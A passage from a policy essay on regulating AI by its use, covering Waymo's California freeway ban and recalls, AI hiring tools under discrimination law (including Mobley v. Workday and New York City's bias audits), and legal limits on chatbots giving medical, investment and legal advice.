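The DMV's decision on Waymo in November 2026 was narrower. In May, Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles for the fault. NHTSA (2026) published that recall before a permanent remedy was ready. Waymo resumed freeway rides in July with new software. In November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic.

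On 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that its corrections work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo can still operate on other streets. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that rules adopted in April let the DMV restrict part of a driverless service.

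NHTSA must find a defect before it can force a company to act, whereas a company with a conditional state permit must satisfy the DMV that its cars are safe. Waymo chose to stop freeway service in other states too. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Including a May recall for driving into floodwater, that made at least five in under a year.

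### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

The best evidence suggests that Waymo's cars are less dangerous than human drivers, despite five recalls. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's own researchers compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes in the same cities, adjusting for where Waymo drove and for crashes that people never reported. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

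The method probably doesn't explain differences that large, though the adjustment for unreported human crashes is an estimate and the researchers had an interest in the result. The study is much weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers cause about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. The data also ended in January 2025, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public.

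A crash rate can also miss particular faults. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the rate, although it has put children at risk. NHTSA therefore needs defect investigations even for a fleet that is safer on average.

### Tesla

Tesla sells driver assistance to private owners, which makes it harder for NHTSA to judge what went wrong in a crash. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers are paying attention. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy four months later, after more crashes involving updated cars. In October 2025 it began investigating about 2.9 million cars with Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, after reports that some ran red lights and drove into oncoming lanes.

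Separately from the Cybercab audit, NHTSA began reviewing a petition on 9 October 2026 that alleges Tesla robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency listed four incidents and no crashes, according to Ámbito's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite*. NHTSA will use the review to decide whether to open an investigation.

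### No national law

The House of Representatives passed a self-driving bill in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* reports that in November 2026 there were still no clear national safety rules for driverless vehicles, only differing state laws. A narrower federal bill, introduced in July, would set standards to stop robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

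Local rules differ widely. Washington, DC, still requires a human safety driver, and a bill there would allow robotaxis by 2028, capped at 800 vehicles, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. An Ohio bill would make the owner of a driverless car responsible for its traffic violations and require ride companies to carry $1 million of insurance. In News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*, a lawyer who supports the bill said that injured people might still have to prove a design flaw to be compensated. He wants owners or makers to be liable automatically.

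### Britain asks for authorisation first

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself on the road, and allows this only if the vehicle can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Ministers must also publish safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

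Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is not liable for offences such as speeding. A service with nobody in charge inside the car needs a licensed operator. The government can suspend an authorisation, and it can be a crime for a company to withhold safety information.

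This settles in advance who is responsible, which Ohio is still debating. Authorisation alone would not have prevented Waymo's school-bus fault, which was introduced by a later update. The British law also provides for monitoring and investigation once vehicles are in use. In 2025 ministers planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026, so there is little record yet to compare with America's.

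### When acting afterwards works

Robotaxis suit use-based regulation unusually well, for four reasons:

- They have one task. Traffic law already says what a driver must do at a school bus, so regulators don't have to invent a standard.
- They have one operator. Waymo develops the software, owns the cars and runs the service, and its fix reached the whole fleet in 12 days.
- People outside the company can count the failures. Crashes leave evidence, police issue citations, and Austin's school buses carry cameras.
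- A regulator can require a fix or take the cars off the road.

Other uses of AI meet fewer of these conditions:

| Use | One task | One operator | Failures outsiders can count | Power to require a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Yes | Yes | Mostly | NHTSA and some states |
| Driver assistance in private cars | Yes | No, the driver shares control | Crashes, but often not who was at fault | NHTSA |
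| Bank's lending model | Yes | Usually the bank | Defaults, but not good borrowers refused | Bank regulators |
| Hospital's sepsis warning | Yes | No, the vendor builds it and the hospital runs it | Only if somebody checks patients' records | FDA, if it is a device |
| General chatbot | No | The developer runs it, but users choose the task | Rarely | Depends on the task |

The visibility of failures is probably the hardest condition to create by law. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a hospital may not realise that a warning came too late. A duty to report failures would not have helped much with Epic's sepsis tool, because the hospitals didn't know it was failing until independent researchers tested it.

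Relying on crash reports and recalls also requires that regulators can tolerate the first failures. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to its school-bus fault, so there was time to learn from the mistakes. The victim of the Cruise crash was badly injured before anyone could act, but one crash could not harm thousands of people. Where the first failure could be a catastrophe, reports afterwards come too late to be the main protection. The same limit applies to the incident reports that SB 53 requires from developers of frontier models.

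## Employment: liability and audits after decisions are made

In the United States, the main control on software that rejects job applicants is discrimination law, which makes employers answer for their decisions afterwards, whatever tool they used. People enforce it through complaints, lawsuits and audits. Employers don't need a permit before they use the software, and no examiner inspects it while they use it. Unlike robotaxi companies, which must report crashes, employers don't have to report bad rejections.

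Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Two other federal statutes protect workers aged 40 and over and people with disabilities. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains that all three apply when a program rejects an applicant before a person has read the application, though none was written with AI in mind. The smallest employers are exempt, but state law often covers them.

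One of the two kinds of claim a worker can bring is disparate treatment, where an employer treats people worse because of a protected characteristic. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, settled the first case about a biased hiring algorithm. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the software had automatically rejected all older applicants.

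The second kind is disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral screens out one group much more than another, even if nobody intended it. Most worries about AI hiring tools concern disparate impact. A model trained on the records of a mostly young, male workforce may give higher scores to applicants who resemble those workers. Graduation year can also act as a proxy for age, and an employment gap can act as a proxy for illness. Under Title VII, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it, but may still lose if another practice would have worked as well with less effect on the group.

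### The four-fifths test

The usual first check for disparate impact is the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and a filter selects 200 of the men and 105 of the women for interviews.

1. The men's selection rate is 200 ÷ 400, or 50%.
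2. The women's selection rate is 105 ÷ 300, or 35%.
3. The impact ratio is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.70, which fails the test. The filter would have had to pass 120 women to reach 0.80.

Failing the rule doesn't prove discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the EEOC's description of it as "merely a rule of thumb". But the company would have to explain the filter. Perhaps it gave points for uninterrupted employment, which lowered the scores of women who had taken time off to raise children. If a version without those points passed 125 women, and the people hired did the job just as well, the company would struggle to defend the original.

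No single applicant could have done this arithmetic, because a woman the filter rejected knows only about her own rejection, and the pattern appears only in the employer's totals.

### The federal retreat

The EEOC can demand those totals, so its willingness to do so matters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing any law on the basis of disparate impact, and told the attorney general and the chair of the EEOC to review pending cases that relied on it. In December the Justice Department ended disparate-impact liability for organisations that receive federal funding, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The EEOC also took down its guidance on assessing whether AI hiring tools have an adverse impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim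 Class Action*.

None of this changed the three statutes. An unjustified filter that passes 50% of men and 35% of women was illegal in 2024 and still is. But the agency best placed to investigate it now has instructions not to prioritize such cases. Any regulator can enforce less when governments change, but the effect is larger in employment than in lending, where lenders must give each rejected applicant an explanation whether or not a regulator is checking.

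Defenders of relying on existing law reply that workers can sue for themselves and that states and cities have their own rules. Both are true, and there is now some evidence about how well these lawsuits and rules work.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private suit is Derek Mobley's 2023 case against Workday, which makes hiring software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, says that Workday's screening system rejected him between 80 and 100 times when he applied for jobs at companies that use it. He doesn't claim that Workday itself was going to employ him.

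Federal discrimination law applies to employers, and Workday argued that it wasn't one. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. But she accepted that Workday could be an agent of the employers that use its software. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that an agent counts as an "employer" under the three statutes. Workday denies the claims. It told ITPro that its customers keep full control of hiring and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

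In May 2025 Judge Lin let applicants over 40 across the country join the age claim together. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) says they may number in the millions. They had applied to different employers for different jobs, but Workday's system had allegedly scored, sorted or screened all of them, and the court treated this as one policy. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* says the decision is preliminary and Workday can contest it after the two sides have exchanged evidence.

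Workday then challenged the age claim itself, arguing in January 2026 that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts, for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have ruled the same way. The AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of the retirees' group AARP, asked to file a brief supporting the applicants. Lin let the claim go ahead, and by early July the court had also refused to let Workday take the question straight to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

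On 22 June 2026 Lin issued another ruling, mostly against Workday. She let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps to screen out people with disabilities. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it (CNA, *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*).

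These rulings did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates against anyone, and no court had done so by July 2026, more than three years after Mobley sued. On a motion to dismiss, the lawyer Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, a court decides only whether the plaintiffs would have a claim if everything they allege were true.

Still, the agency theory would strengthen the use-based approach if it survives. Existing employment statutes would then cover the company that built the hiring system, without any new rule on AI models. This would help because a small employer may have too few applicants to show any pattern, while the vendor's records cover all of its customers.

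Few people have sued as Mobley did, even though more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys that CNA cites. Experts attribute the lack of lawsuits to the complexity of such cases and the fact that many applicants don't know a program assessed them.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to fix that second problem. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios each year, post a summary on their website and tell candidates about its use. The ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, two of the main issues in the Workday case.

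The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure. Legislators hoped that publicity would reduce bias, because applicants could avoid biased employers and vendors would improve their products.

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

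These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person's judgement. Suppose two companies buy the same program for ranking CVs, and applicants can't tell that they use it differently. The company that says the ranking matters more than anything else needs an audit, while the one that says the ranking and the cover letter count equally doesn't.

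Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, which may be the clearest sign that the law changed anybody's behaviour.

Even employers that accept that the law covers them have a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, while a published impact ratio below 0.8 could support a much more expensive lawsuit. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. This may be because the tools rarely produce large disparities, but auditors told other researchers that many products on the market fail the four-fifths test. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

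### What the audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, 116 in all, up to November 2024. The results were worse in this larger set. At least one group had a ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, though an audit that compares many groups is more likely to include a low ratio.

Missing data makes the better results hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculations left them out. Suppose an audit covers 100 men, of whom 50 pass, and 100 women, of whom 45 pass. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.90, a favorable result. Now suppose another 40 applicants did not give their sex. If all 40 were women the tool had rejected, the women's pass rate would be 45 ÷ 140, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If all 40 were women who had passed, the ratio would be 1.21.

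Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation for the audits that disclosed enough information. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the worst case is unlikely. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest.

The law's method can also miss disparities in who gets interviewed. For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scored above the median, but an employer might interview only the top tenth. If 260 of 500 men and 240 of 500 women score in the top half, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the top tenth contains 65 men and 35 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.54, and the audit doesn't have to include it.

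An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from other companies using the same tool, even if the audit includes little or none of the employer's own data. When there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so their audits provided no information about the tool.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to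 the employer.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had not used its own procedures for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had the expertise.

In response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not research why it received so few complaints or set up a process to look for violations without waiting for a complaint. That seems the wrong place to save resources, because applicants can't see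 the violations.

The politics have since changed. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget for the department under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The department has warned companies about using algorithms in ways that harm workers. But its largest recent success, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, was about pay.

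Local Law 144 reflects poorly on use-based rules, but much of the trouble comes from choices that the city could have made differently. Whether the law applies depends on how an employer describes its own decisions. The duty to publish audits would also be easier to check if employers had to file them with the city, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. The enforcement record is harder to excuse, because it undermines the assumption that an existing regulator will have the skill and interest to take on AI.

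### Colorado's law, before and after

Colorado's more ambitious 2024 AI Act required the makers and users of "high-risk" systems to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Users also had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' impact. Legislators postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the original act never took effect.

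Colorado's new law dropped the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The remaining provisions mostly give rights to people subject to the decisions.

Suppose a Denver company uses a program to rank applicants and rejects one partly because of her rank. The company must already have given notice that it uses such technology. Within 30 days of the rejection, it must explain the decision and the program's part in it in plain language, and tell her how to get more information and request meaningful human review. These duties are close to the lender's duty to give reasons, and they solve the problem of applicants never learning that a program assessed them.

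Colorado's statute also answers part of the question Workday is litigating. Developers and the companies that use their tools share liability for discrimination according to their relative fault, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. Developers are generally liable only for uses they intended or marketed, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Overhauls Its AI Law*.

Colorado's law excludes general-purpose language models if nobody has configured or marketed them for consequential decisions and their terms forbid that use (National Law Review, *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions*, 2026). This could leave a gap in coverage, because a manager who ignores the terms and asks a chatbot to rank 200 CVs may be using excluded technology. Mondaq's lawyers expect the law to cover most uses of language models, and ordinary discrimination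 law would still apply to the manager's employer either way.

Again, only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, after giving companies 60 days to fix a violation, and rejected applicants can't sue under it. The attorney general's office has said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement. He wants either a delay of at least a year or the promise written into the rules. Workers also have reason to dislike this discretion, since a later attorney general could enforce the law less.

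### Illinois, California and other states

Illinois gives workers more power to bring cases themselves. Since 1 January 2026 its human rights law has forbidden employers to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, even if they didn't intend it. Employers can't use postcodes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic, and they must tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal. A worker who suspects discrimination can file a charge with the state, and can ultimately win damages and legal fees in court. The state has drafted detailed rules on the notices, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

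California relied on its existing civil-rights regulations, which make it unlawful to use an automated system that discriminates against applicants or employees. Employers that cite bias testing to defend a tool will have to show how good, recent and broad the testing was. This gives companies a better incentive than New York City's rule does, because they benefit from thorough testing and can't avoid California's rule by describing their hiring process differently.

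Since October 2026, Connecticut has required notice of automated employment decisions and barred employers from using their reliance on AI as a defense against discrimination claims. New Jersey's attorney general says employers are liable for biased tools they bought, even if they don't understand how the tools work, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Takes The Lead On AI Accountability In The Workplace*. In December 2025, the same month as the Justice Department's rule, New York State wrote disparate impact expressly into its human rights law.

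States have replaced much of what the federal government gave up, but only for people who live or work in those states. A Texas applicant rejected by a Texas employer's software can sue under the federal statutes if she finds a lawyer to take the case. She may also be able to sue under California law. Workday argued that it made no sense to apply that law to a Texan applying for a job in Texas. The plaintiffs replied that Workday designed, trained and ran its screening from its California headquarters, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, and Lin agreed that this would be enough if they can prove it.

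## General-purpose assistants that give medical, financial or legal help

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude has no set purpose until the user supplies one, unlike software that an employer has chosen to screen job applicants. In one evening, a 58-year-old woman might ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital about the tight feeling she has had in her chest since lunch, whether to move the $200,000 she has in a bond fund into technology shares, and how to get back the $1,800 deposit her former landlord has kept.

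In the United States, doctors and lawyers need licences to practise, and people who give investment advice as a business generally have to register as investment advisers. A company whose chatbot answers medical, financial and legal questions does so without any of these permissions, for a different legal reason in each case.

### The chest pain

Whether software falls under medical regulation depends on its intended use. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare four days later, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* (2026). Both let people connect their medical records to a chatbot. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, OpenAI lists uses such as understanding test results and preparing for a doctor's appointment, but says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It also estimates that over 230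 million people a week already ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

The disclaimer matters because ChatGPT Health has few other ways to avoid being a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that Congress's exclusion for software that advises on care covers only advice to health professionals. To avoid being a device, a chatbot for patients must therefore either have no medical purpose in the legal sense or qualify for the agency's lenient policy on wellness products. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative AI advice to its over-the-counter product in 2024 and said it didn't need to apply to the FDA.

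Two student authors argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that OpenAI's disclaimer isn't enough. The FDA can also consider a product's design, the way a company distributes it and what the company knows about how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms, and the students treat the absence of guardrails against such questions as a design choice. OpenAI's marketing even showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms, according to Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?*

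This argument is fairly strong for ChatGPT Health, since a company that invites people to upload their blood tests should expect them to ask what is wrong. It is weaker for an ordinary chatbot, because if knowing that customers ask about illness were enough to make a product a medical device, a search engine would be one too.

The FDA has shown little interest in the argument. The day before ChatGPT Health launched, Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said the agency would limit its regulation of some health technology, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health To Connect Medical Records, Wellness Apps* reports. Consumer chatbots were still outside the agency's oversight in September. Its August discussion paper on generative AI devices doesn't settle which functions count as devices, and formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly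 Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The paper does indicate how the agency would rank the woman's question if it had jurisdiction. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives examples from the paper's risk scale in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high. The software only supplies information in both cases.

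The same medical answer may count as riskier when given to a patient than to a doctor, because the patient can't check it. The paper counts needless emergency visits as a harm, so a chatbot can't avoid risk by sending everyone to hospital. The FDA therefore regards medical advice to patients as one of the riskier kinds, but a company can offer it without review if it describes its product carefully.

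### Two companies that went to the FDA

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin. Its maker calls it the first cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The language model only handles the spoken or typed conversation, and a fixed algorithm works out the dose.

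According to the FDA's summary of its decision, UpDoc's algorithm follows a treatment plan set by the patient's clinician, who can monitor the patient's readings on a separate web page. The agency compared the product with an older one, d-Nav, and put UpDoc in the same category as drug-dose calculators.

UpDoc seems to be an exception to the health department's September statement that the FDA had authorised no generative device. The most likely explanation is that the agency doesn't count the app as one, because the language model doesn't choose the dose. A general chatbot can discuss the same patient's insulin without a clinician's plan or a fixed algorithm, and its developer doesn't need clearance unless it intends the chatbot for that use.

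The therapy chatbot Woebot launched in 2017, and in 2021 the FDA gave breakthrough status to a version for postpartum depression, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Its maker closed the app on 30 June 2025. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, told the health reporter Aguilar (2025) that the app closed because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

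Woebot's founder is not a neutral source on why her company failed, and Woebot also had to compete with chatbots that could talk about anything. Still, the incentive clearly favors general products, because a company that builds a tool for one medical task and says so has to pay to prove that it works, while a company whose general product does the same task on request does not.

### Therapy and the states

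Illinois tried to regulate AI therapy without waiting for the FDA. A law Governor Pritzker signed in August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with a client's consent, for some supporting tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation.

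The Illinois act applies to those who offer therapy, so general chatbots are in much the same position as under device law. It exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. If someone who can't sleep tells ChatGPT about a divorce, the developer can argue that it offered conversation and the user made it therapy. A company that called its app an "AI therapist" could not make that argument.

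Nevada also restricted AI mental-health care in 2025, while Utah focused on privacy and on telling users that they are talking to a machine. App developers, policymakers and mental-health advocates said that this patchwork of state laws neither protected users nor held makers of harmful products accountable, according to Fortune (2025). Many people already use language models for mental health. A speaker at an FDA advisory meeting cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users had done so, and said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

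The committee at that meeting considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression, according to Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). Unlike the general-purpose assistants people confide in, a prescribed chatbot would have a label, a known patient and a clinician to call.

### The savings

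Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is broadly anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. This definition is harder for a chatbot company to avoid because it depends more on what the company does than on the purpose it claims. A monthly subscription may count as pay, and an answer about whether to sell a bond fund is plainly about securities. The company's best argument is probably that its business is selling a general tool.

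The act also excludes genuine publications that circulate generally. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court used this exclusion to let a man keep publishing investment newsletters, which gave every reader the same advice, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had revoked his registration. A chatbot that starts from the woman's age and savings is a poor match for a newsletter because nobody else receives the advice it gives her.

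The SEC does not appear to have brought a case against the maker of a general chatbot on the theory that its answers are personal investment advice sold for money. A disclaimer such as "this is not financial advice" is useful evidence that a company doesn't present itself as an adviser, but it wouldn't help much if a court accepted that theory. General chatbots seem to have stayed outside investment adviser law mainly because nobody has tested whether it applies to them.

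Robo-advisers are programs that ask about a customer's age, income and tolerance for losses and then invest the customer's money. Their operators do register as investment advisers, owe clients a duty of loyalty and must disclose conflicts of interest. In 2022 Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges over its robo-adviser. The firm had kept part of each portfolio in cash, which earned money for Schwab, without telling clients that its own analysis showed the cash would lower their returns in most market conditions.

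If a chatbot company took money from fund managers and its answers began to favour their funds, a user would have to rely on general laws against deception. An SEC examiner would have no reason to visit the company, and the user could not notice the pattern from her own conversation.

### The deposit

Every American state forbids the unauthorised practice of law, but each defines it differently. Most distinguish publishing general legal information, which anyone may do, from applying the law to a particular person's situation. A page on deposit rules is general information, but a chatbot that reads the woman's lease, works out that the landlord missed a deadline and drafts her claim looks much more like a lawyer.

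Texas faced this question with older software in 1999, when a federal court ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, amounted to the unlicensed practice of law. Within months the legislature changed the statute to exclude software that clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and the court's order was vacated.

A disclaimer has a definite legal effect in Texas because the legislature wrote it into the exemption. In most other states it is only evidence that the company wasn't posing as a lawyer, and it doesn't make the draft claim correct. OpenAI's usage policies go further. Since October 2025 they have barred people from using its services to provide tailored legal or medical advice without involving a licensed professional. That may protect OpenAI against a business that resells its answers as legal advice,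 but it doesn't help the woman.

In England, anyone may give legal advice, and only certain activities, such as conducting a court case, are reserved for authorised people. A firm called Garfield needed permission in 2025 because its AI system helps small businesses recover unpaid debts through the courts. The regulator of solicitors authorised it on condition that the client approves each step, the system does not propose case law (because language models invent cases), and named solicitors are responsible for the work.

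DoNotPay, an American company that sold itself as a replacement for lawyers, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged this advertising, alleging that the company had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer. Under a settlement that became final in 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to warn past subscribers about the product's limits. The FTC would have had a much weaker case against a company that described the same software modestly.

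### How good the help is

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiment on lay users. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever source they normally would, such as a search engine.

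When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

Users often left out important details, and they didn't always pick the right answer from the several possibilities the models offered. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to get emergency help and the other to lie down in a dark room.

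The participants were imagining an illness, which may have made them less careful than a frightened patient. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable and may respond with better questions. But the 2024 models already had most of the answers, so more medical knowledge alone would not fix a failure that came from the conversation. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that tests of a model's abilities are often only loosely related to its performance on real tasks.

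Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), at Mount Sinai in New York, tested ChatGPT Health on 60 scenarios written by clinicians. They varied details such as the patient's sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms, which produced 960 answers. ChatGPT Health recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. For example, it advised some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the results don't include the errors that ordinary users introduce.

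Evidence about legal help is thinner. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 288 lay people read legal advice written by lawyers and by ChatGPT. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice, though they could tell the two apart better than chance when asked. The experiments measured trust, not whether the advice was right. Participants' willingness to act on ChatGPT's advice is still worrying, because disclaimers are supposed to make people more cautious.

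### Europe's rule on changing the purpose

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. The Act lists emergency triage as high-risk, for example. Once the high-risk duties apply, a hospital that sets up a general chatbot to rank patients arriving in its emergency department will have to manage the risks, document the system, provide for human oversight and have its compliance assessed, as if it had built the product.

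The original developer must give the hospital information and reasonable technical help. But it does not have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A disclaimer can therefore limit a developer's obligations in Europe too, while leaving the hospital with its own duties and much less of the knowledge it needs to meet them.

The rule makes sense for a hospital, which has lawyers and a choice of suppliers, but it doesn't protect a woman in Lyon who asks the same chatbot about her own chest. The Act exempts private individuals from the duties it places on users of AI systems, and her question doesn't change the purpose the developer states in its instructions and advertising. The developer still has general duties, including telling people that they are talking to a machine, but nobody has a high-risk provider's duty to make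 sure the answer is sound.

Investment advice and legal help for consumers aren't on the high-risk list, although lending decisions and some uses by courts are. Financial regulators oversee European robo-advisers instead, much as they do American ones.

### Whether other law fills the space

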